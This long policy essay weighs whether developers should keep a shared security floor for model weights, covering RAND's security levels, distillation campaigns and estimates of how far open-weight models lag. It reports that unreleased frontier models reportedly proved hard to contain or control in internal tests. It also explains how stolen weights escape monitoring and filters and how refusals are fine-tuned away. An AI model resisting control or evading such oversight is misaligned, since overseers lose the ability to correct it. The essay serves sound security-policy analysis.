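# Whether a shared security floor for AI model weights is worth keeping when open-weight models and non-signatory developers are close behind

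## What a security floor is and why open models call it into question

A security floor is a minimum level of protection against theft that several AI developers promise to keep for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers that join such a pledge are signatories and the rest are non-signatories, though a company may sign one pledge and not another. Supporters of a floor argue that criminals or a hostile state could use a stolen copy of a powerful model with nobody monitoring them. Sceptics answer that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reach similar abilities within months, and that some non-signatories also have strong models. If they are right, signatories are spending money to protect abilities that attackers could soon get elsewhere.

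### What weights are and what a thief gets

A developer trains a language model by running enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

Most later writers on guarding weights start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing time, data and improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the weights has to assemble all of these inputs itself, while a thief who has them needs only the architecture (the plan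 of how the weights fit together) and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

Theft also removes most of a developer's safeguards against misuse. Monitoring and account bans don't work once somebody runs the model outside the developer's own service. Trained refusals stay in the weights, but a thief can undo them by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on examples the thief chooses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, compare a stolen closed model to an open-weight one and find the stolen model worse, because it is on average more capable and the people holding it have no reputation or customers to lose.

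In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick personal list rather than a study, Dave Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs. Weights also reveal little about how the developer trained them. Banerjee sees more value in removing a model's safeguards and in stealing a model before its developer releases it, above all one that speeds up AI research.

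As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. RAND had counted at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

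### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model, if at all, through a controlled service, either a chat application or an interface to which their own software sends requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. An open-weight model's weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open source" is a stricter term, because it traditionally also requires releasing the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. Developers may attach licence terms to an open-weight model, but these are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

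The key issue for a security floor is control after release. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, watch for abuse and cut people off, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this. Hosting sites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. RAND concluded in 2024 that once a model is public, there is no point in guarding particular copies of it.

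Open-weight models have real benefits, and their defenders count security among them. People can adapt the models to neglected languages or run them on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. In an industry letter of July 2026, Microsoft (2026) and other technology companies argued that a broad community of researchers finds and repairs flaws that outsiders could never detect in a closed model. They also pointed out that closed models "can be breached", which is true but is as much a reason to improve security as to release models openly. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, replied that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", but disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It argued that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing a defence takes years.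 Neither side showed whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more, and the answer may well differ between software and biology, because defenders can patch software flaws but not pathogens.

### RAND's five security levels

A security floor is usually set using RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop.

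| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and untargeted attacks sprayed at everyone |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
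| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND built the scale by sorting attackers into five classes of resources and skill, OC1 to OC5, and listing 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords to bribed staff and armed break-ins. It then asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class. RAND placed a defence against a given method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

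RAND's claims grow more cautious towards the top of its scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that pledges SL4 is therefore promising an outcome that specialists do not know how to guarantee. RAND also says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

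In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being, but in August 2026 its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for SL5 facilities that operators could build today from proven technologies. The design covers running finished models, not training them. It limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The non-profit SL5 Task Force is working on the harder problem of securing a whole laboratory. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft's goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

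RAND has also applied the five-level idea to research know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that know-how is harder to contain than weights, because a short conversation can be enough to reveal it.

### Why developers would promise together

The main drawback of strong security is that it slows research, because restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to work on them. Miles Brundage observed in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that tightened everything at once and saw its research slow by half would therefore fall behind. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, adds that a developer may hold back on security because it believes its peers are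 doing the same. A shared floor removes that reason for holding back, at least among the developers who join.

Mitch and colleagues compared several ways of governing AI security and rated voluntary industry certification medium-low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. Voluntary standards tend to weaken to whatever participants will accept. They also warned that strict requirements on American developers could give an advantage to competitors, such as those in China, that face no similar requirements.

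Security floors can differ in which models they cover as well as in how much protection they require. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 proposal, would apply a floor only to models that a company uses internally and that pose more risk than its leading public model. It proposes protecting those models roughly well enough to stop OC4 attackers on RAND's scale. Such a floor would not cover most released models, so the proposal already concedes part of the sceptics' case.

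### The sceptical argument

*“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett, replies directly to RAND. Muffett accepts the recommended measures as sound practice for a company's personnel database but calls them useless for frontier weights. The essay's main evidence is the history of Unix, an operating system whose source code AT&T tried to control from about 1975. Universities needed the code for research, people copied it in defiance of the licences, and by about 1995 the freely available Linux had made that effort irrelevant. Muffett thinks AI is going the same way faster, since less than two years separated the first leak of a big company's model from hobbyists running very large open-weight models on $1,500 computers.

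The history shows that secrecy about software erodes. It shows less about whether a delay is worth having, because nobody was in danger from an early copy of Unix. Twenty years also passed before Linux was a credible replacement. For AI the sceptics speak of months, and the argument needs that difference. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Comparable capability is soon public. Within months of a strong closed model, somebody releases an open-weight model that can do much the same. ("Measuring how far behind open models are" tests this for general ability; "Checking the lag on a dangerous capability" tests it for a single ability that worries security specialists.)
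2. Nobody needs to steal what anyone can download. ("Listing what the floor protects and what leaves by other routes" tests this, and "Counting the developers outside the pledge" tests it for capability that outsiders hold without publishing.)
3. So protection buys only the lag, the time between the first closed model to reach a capability level and the first open-weight model to reach it. (This follows from 1 and 2, and "Listing what the floor protects" also tests whether a floor buys anything else.)
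4. The lag is short. ("Measuring how far behind open models are" puts figures on it.)
5. So the floor is worth little. ("Working out what the time gained is worth" tests the step from 4 to 5. "Reading the clauses that let signatories lower their protection" examines what happens when signatories act on this conclusion, and "Choosing what to protect, how strongly and for how long" asks what kind of floor could survive it.)

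The sceptics' argument depends on what counts as "comparable". RAND's remark that guarding public models is pointless was about copies of the same model. The sceptics extend it to different models of similar ability, but two models can score alike on general tests while only one can, for example, break into a well-defended network.

Premise 2 holds for a thief who wants some capable model and can wait, but not for one who wants the best model now or a model that its developer has never released. Comparisons of published models don't show the gap between the best models developers have released (the public frontier) and the best they have (the internal frontier). Thiergart and colleagues have unreleased models in mind, since their main use for SL5 is a company close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more for internal work than for serving customers. Banerjee grants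 that frontier weights are worth little "on the margin" if open-weight models are a couple of months behind, but makes the same exception for unreleased models.

The lag may also depend partly on the floor, although premises 3 and 4 treat it as fixed. A lagging developer, or a state backing it, could catch up sooner by stealing an unreleased model and using it for AI research. A thief who posted stolen weights online would end the lag within hours. We therefore can't infer from a short lag under decent security how short it would be under bad security.

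Brundage accepts the sceptics' point that some weights are not worth protecting, but argues that some always will be, because they cost billions or are used for especially sensitive work. This does not answer the sceptics' argument about ordinary released models. The remaining dispute is over how many models are exceptions and whether a pledge distinguishes them from the rest.

The argument is also a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If an open-weight model offers the same help, theft of the closed one adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers assess a series of releases this way, each release can look acceptable compared with the one before while the total risk climbs.

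### Three kinds of outsider

"Other companies have it too" can mean three different things, and they have different consequences for a floor.

The case against a shared security floor is strongest when a non-signatory developer publishes its weights, because nobody has to steal the model, everyone can get it, and nobody can take it back. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Testing before release is limited. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 and found only one that met all four of the practices it proposes. But because the release is public, defenders can download the model on the same day as attackers and study what it can do.

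A non-signatory may instead keep its weights closed but guard them badly. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers commit to keeping out cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments at all. Developers without public commitments may still have strong security, but a thief who finds a signatory too hard to break into will look for a less protected developer with a similar model. The thief then gains the capability, possibly without anyone else knowing, and defenders get no copy to examine. This makes the existing floor less effective, but it is also a reason to bring more developers under it, since better security at the non-signatory would close the gap.

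A non-signatory may also hold a strong model in secret. Anthropic suggested in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret" and handed only to the Chinese military and security services. A pledge among other companies cannot take such a model away, but criminals cannot download it, and the signatories' weights remain just as worth stealing. A state whose secret programme is slightly behind perhaps has the strongest motive to steal them, and only the upper levels of RAND's scale are meant to stop it.

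## Listing what the floor protects and what leaves by other routes

Open-weight models remove the need to steal weights, as the sceptics argue, only where a download offers the same thing as a theft. A thief can get the best released model months before an open-weight model matches it, models the developer has never released, a closed model that nobody monitors, and a stronger base for further training. Open-weight models are a good substitute for some of these and no substitute for others. Competitors also gain capability by routes that involve no theft of weights, and a security floor for weights does nothing about those.

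### What a thief gets that a downloader does not

The sceptical argument applies most directly to the best released model. Someone who steals it today gets an ability that no downloadable model offers until open-weight models catch up. After that, the theft gives them very little, and the developer has moved on to a newer model. If attackers can't do much harm in those few months, the sceptics are right about released models.

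Freedom from monitoring is harder to judge, because open-weight models are unmonitored too, and a thief who only wants privacy can download one. Theft adds top ability without supervision, and the value of that depends on how much misuse the supervision was preventing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some evidence, describing operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose activity fitted public reporting on the Russian state-linked hackers Midnight Blizzard, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used Claude to break into companies. Anthropic stopped both and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it saw fit. It would not have known about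 either group if they had been running stolen weights on their own machines.

Monitoring can be slow, though. Anthropic also found a researcher outside the United States who had used Claude for several weeks in work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In this case, the automatic filters around the stronger models mattered more than the monitoring. They block high-risk biology, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited help. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends entirely on control of the service, because the filters run alongside the model and are not part of its weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

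Joint tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute give some idea of what a stolen copy could do. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of closed American models to measure their full hacking ability, and a thief would hold the models in roughly that condition. The best of them took control of the target software in about half of 41 tasks. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights, did so in none. In July 2026, a stolen closed model would therefore have been much more useful for this kind of attack than a downloaded open-weight one.

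A stolen model is also a base for further training. The thief can remove its refusals, train it for a specialised task, or use it to produce training material for other models without paying for access or risking a ban. An open-weight model can serve as a base too, so the sceptical argument depends on how much better the stolen model is and on who stole it. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals costs little, but improving a frontier model takes specialists and a great deal of computing power, which few thieves have.

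### Unreleased models

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

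These sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but the published mathematics supports their claim. As Mills recalled, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. That settles the matter for mathematics, but the public has less evidence about hacking and AI research, which the sources also listed among the areas of rapid advance. Mills attributed an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, to unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face fought off an attack by OpenAI models with considerable effort and with the help of open-weight models. The incident is evidence that open models are useful for defence.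 It also suggests what somebody could do by deliberately aiming a stolen internal model at a target.

The sceptical argument does not apply to these models, because no open-weight model competes with them. It may come to apply to even fewer models. Mills found that people inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. If that happened, open-weight models could match the best public models while falling further behind the best internal ones, and a sceptic relying on public rankings would underestimate how much was left to protect.

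Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said it had delayed the first and largest stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's delay is an example of a developer giving up time for security, a sacrifice that companies are reluctant to make alone.

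### Which attackers would still steal

RAND sorts attackers by their skill and resources. For the sceptical argument it matters more what each of them could have without stealing anything.

A criminal group that can wait for open-weight models to catch up has the least reason to steal a model for its own use. Fraud, extortion and break-ins at poorly defended companies do not require the best model. Anthropic found that criminals and lone political hackers, using models below its top tier, had kept up campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such a campaign would have needed several skilled operators. An open-weight model of similar strength would serve these attackers just as well, and nobody could ban them from using it.

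Criminals might still steal weights for ransom. ShinyHunters steals data and demands money not to publish it, and the same method would work on an AI developer. The threat would matter little if open-weight releases had already matched the stolen model, but it would be very serious for an unreleased one. If the developer refused to pay, the group might post the weights for anyone to download. The leak could therefore be the worst result of a criminal theft, whatever the thieves themselves could do with the model.

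A state without a leading laboratory gains a lot from open-weight models. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research institute, Remler (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with strong systems that anyone can download. An intelligence service that runs one of these on its own computers doesn't reveal its targets to a foreign company, whereas the Russian-linked group revealed its targets to Anthropic. Theft would give such a state a better model until open-weight models caught up, and some protection if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights. But without a laboratory the state could probably not improve the stolen model, and its advantage would fade as new models came out. For such states, the sceptics have a fairly strong case about released models but none about unreleased ones.

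A state whose own developers are months behind, such as China, is in a different position. Remler cites a 2017 law that obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" meant to make commercial advances available to the armed forces. Practical obstacles slow this, but Remler judges that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request. Such a state already has whatever can be downloaded. It wants the capabilities that the best models have and its own lack, which open-weight releases do not supply. It also has the engineers and computing power to use a stolen model as the base for its next one.

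Sceptics can reply that this state will reach the same level within months anyway. That is a good reply if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as breaking into a power grid, but a weaker one if the state wants to lead, since the leader will have moved on by the time the state's own developers catch up. Remler argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do and not by how far behind they are, because a system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. Policy based on rankings, Remler writes, breeds complacency when the American lead grows and "defeatism when the gap narrows". By Remler's standard, guarding an American model no longer keeps an ability from Beijing once Chinese developers have it themselves, but it does until then, even if the rankings show only a small gap.

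### How distillation works

A security floor guards against the copying of weight files. Capability can also leave a company through the answers its models give to customers, by a method called distillation. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and then trains a weaker model, the student, to give the same answers.

In the simplest version, the teacher answers a prompt *x* with a sequence of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ. At each position the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights, written θ, so as to reduce

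$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

averaged over all the prompts. The sum is small when the student finds each token of the teacher's answer likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After enough examples the student answers new prompts in the teacher's way as well.

A teacher model's reasoning steps on a hard problem teach a student model much more about how to solve the next one than the final answer does. This is why developers now hide or summarise the reasoning that their models write before answering. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracting this protected reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. A teacher model can also set exercises and mark the student's attempts, which supports reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

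Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling someone else's model yields less than stealing its weights. Whoever does it needs a base model and computing power, can distill only models they can access, and captures only what their prompts draw out. Somebody who has stolen the weights can run the model without limit, read all of its reasoning, and see the probability it assigned to every possible token, so stolen weights are also the best material for distillation.

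Trained refusals may not survive distillation. Anthropic says the safeguards that protect Claude from misuse do not transfer when another laboratory distils it. That laboratory could still choose to train refusals into its own model.

### The accusations and the replies

The American companies' accusations grew in number and size during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is accurate, a competitor can begin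 learning from a new model within a day of its release.

In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba. Lawfare reported the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic argued that such campaigns would bring Chinese companies sooner to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had not opened to the general public. By September Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese developers and published totals for five of them. (Zhipu is the company that trades outside China as Z.ai.)

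| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

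SenseTime and MiniMax were the other two. The totals are misleading because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, so part of the traffic served customers, though the companies may also have saved some of it for training. Over one ten-day stretch, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

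OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek when it wrote to the House of Representatives in February, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). On 30 September it announced that it had disrupted a campaign, first observed in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. Better protection of the weights would not have stopped the campaign, because it did not involve stealing them. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

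The US government took the companies' side. In April the White House issued a memorandum on "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that in July the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to Caixin Global, the agencies called distillation "the core" of these firms' development strategy and repeated the claim about Fable and K3.

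That last claim doesn't fit well with Anthropic's own account. In its September report, Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, a tier below Fable, and names Fable as a target only for Zhipu. Officials may have had other information. But when reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about K3, he would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

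The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by press time in June. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who described distillation as a common industry technique and the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which later appeared on Anthropic's list. Academics at Fudan University criticised the White House memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls.

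Some of the pushback came from American companies. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a joint letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised extraction of data. In August Meta released an open-weight model and drew attention to its use of distillation in training, according to Caixin Global. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and Nvidia sells chips to developers of open models. Critics of the accusations dispute whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened. Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to make large-scale distillation likely, but outsiders cannot check them because the logs belong to Anthropic.

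### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reveal

If distillation left a recognisable mark on a model, outsiders could test for it without seeing anyone's logs. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 might show such a mark. K3 did well on general benchmarks, but the British and American institutes found it far behind the best American models at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of it. A model trained on those answers might therefore do well in general but poorly at hacking, as K3 did.

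This was The Decoder's inference, and CAISI and the UK institute did not mention distillation in their assessment. A developer that had never used Claude could produce the same pattern by putting less effort into hacking skills, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored lower than K3. Anthropic also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model towards dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. This weakens the proposed mechanism. The pattern in K3's scores is compatible with distillation but is weak evidence for it.

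*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Z.ai attributed the gains to further training on an unchanged base model. But Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai's researchers built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws, collected solutions from another American developer's top model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results.

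Both accounts can be true. Distillation is a form of further training, so Z.ai's statement rules out a new base model as the cause of the improvement but does not establish where the training material came from. Anthropic has not shown how much of the improvement came from the other company's answers and how much from Z.ai's own exercises and methods.

Either way, GLM-5.3 is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve a lead by securing one model. Anthropic had observed no attempts to distil the Mythos models, and it says that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of the safeguards. If Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 was also right, Z.ai came close to a model that it had not distilled and, as far as anyone knows, had not stolen. That supports the sceptics' first premise, at least for this ability. If, as Z.ai says, more training on the same base can add so much, a stronger stolen base would be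 worth more to a capable developer than its scores at the time of the theft suggest.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody has measured well how much distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, and claims about it range from cautious to sweeping. The Brookings Institution, as summarised by Just Security, thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the frontier with far less computing power. CNAS (2026), in a report separate from Remler's, listed distillation among the factors that let China remain "an even faster follower". Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The American agencies went furthest, calling distillation the core of the strategy. None of them estimated the effect in months, and EconoTimes noted that the disclosures do not quantify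 the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that Zhang Yiming, founder of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that the head of a large AI company expected distillation to save time. ByteDance is on neither of Anthropic's lists, but comparing its progress with that of the accused companies would be a crude test, because it also differs from them in money, staff and computing power.

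A proper experiment would train the same base model twice with the same computing power, once with a stronger model's answers and once without. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. But converting a gain in test scores into time saved would require knowing how long the developer would have needed to make the same improvement alone.

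Changes in the lag during 2027 may provide a rougher answer. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, EconoTimes reported. If the lag grows, that will be evidence that distillation had been keeping it short. If it stays the same, either distillation mattered less than Anthropic claims or the distillers found other models to distill. The second is a real possibility, because Zhipu had already turned from Fable to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

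If competitors are catching up largely through distillation, the leading developers are partly allowing it and could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their models. If competitors are relying on their own research instead, neither keeping weights secret nor controlling the service more tightly will slow them much.

### Published methods and staff who move

Competitors would keep learning even if distillation stopped, because researchers publish methods that anyone with enough computing power can try. Leading developers learn from their competitors' papers too. According to EconoTimes, the Carnegie Endowment found that in a sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Conference authors are only part of the workforce, and companies often don't publish their most valuable methods. Still, the figures suggest that Chinese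 developers can do more than copy.

Employees can take unpublished knowledge with them when they leave. A researcher who joins a competitor knows which approaches worked and, just as usefully, which expensive ones failed. Securing the weights does not prevent this. How much staff moves help competitors is even harder to measure than how much distillation does, because conversations leave no request logs.

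### What this means for a floor that covers only weights

A developer could keep its weights in a facility built to SL5 and still have its model distilled, as long as customers can query it. Raising the security level doesn't help, because distillers work from the model's answers and don't need access to the weights. Defences against distillation have to be part of the service. In Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, Brockman said that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to recognise distillation from the way people use its models. A company could do none of this and still fully comply with a pledge about weights.

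A shared floor is meant to stop attackers from turning to the least protected developer, and defence against distillation faces the same problem. When Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Fable, it saw Zhipu's employees switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model. A developer that tightens its service alone loses some customers' goodwill and sends distillers to its competitors. If this is a good reason for a common standard on weights, it is also a good reason for one on access.

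For a model that millions of people already use, weight security prevents immediate, complete copying but not slow, partial copying through distillation. It matters more when fewer people can query the model. Nobody outside the company can distil a model that is only used internally, so a rival would have to steal the weights or learn what the staff know. If Anthropic and OpenAI start keeping their best models to themselves, rivals will have more reason to go after those models' weights.

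## Measuring how far behind open models are

For released models, the sceptics' case depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread arises because researchers measured different things, such as average scores across many general tests or performance in a simulated attack on a company's network.

### How to calculate the lag

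Take an open-weight model's score on a test and the day its weights became public. Find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates. Suppose the open-weight model *m* scores *s*(*m*), its weights come out on day *w*(*m*), and *C*(*t*) is the best score of any closed model available by day *t*. The lag is then

$$L(m) = w(m) - \min\{\,t : C(t) \ge s(m)\,\}$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this calculation for major releases since May 2024. It uses scores from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) maintains to track models over time on one continuous scale. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

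By 3 December, Raschka's figure for the same model had risen to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed, and newer closed models did not affect the figure. The best downloadable model now matched a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier.

The 64-day figure is the lag in the strict sense, which is how long people waited for an open-weight model at that level. The 93-day figure is how far behind the leading open-weight model was on one particular date. The second figure grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out, so open models look much further behind just before a big release than just after it.

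Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, for a lag of 175 days. It was the best American open-weight model, but by this measure it was about three months behind the best Chinese one. An attacker can download either, so the lag that matters for a security floor is the Chinese model's.

A strong release can also close several gaps at once, and the release-day figure includes only the smallest. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to pass 323 as well as 337, the lag at 323 was 148 days. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

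All these figures are for levels that open-weight models have already reached. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had matched it. Anyone deciding how well to guard Fable 5.2 has to guess from earlier lags how long open-weight models will take to catch up with it.

### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed altogether. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

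In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the estimate for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months. This is weak evidence that the lag was growing, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval. The two calculations also differ, since the first averaged the lag over levels of ability, while the second averaged it over days and so included the time when the leading open-weight model was getting older without being replaced.

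The May estimate also depends on what counts as a match. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best-estimate score, the lag grew from four months to six. A model that wins in only 5% of recalculations is probably the weaker one, so six months is the better estimate of how long open models take to draw level.

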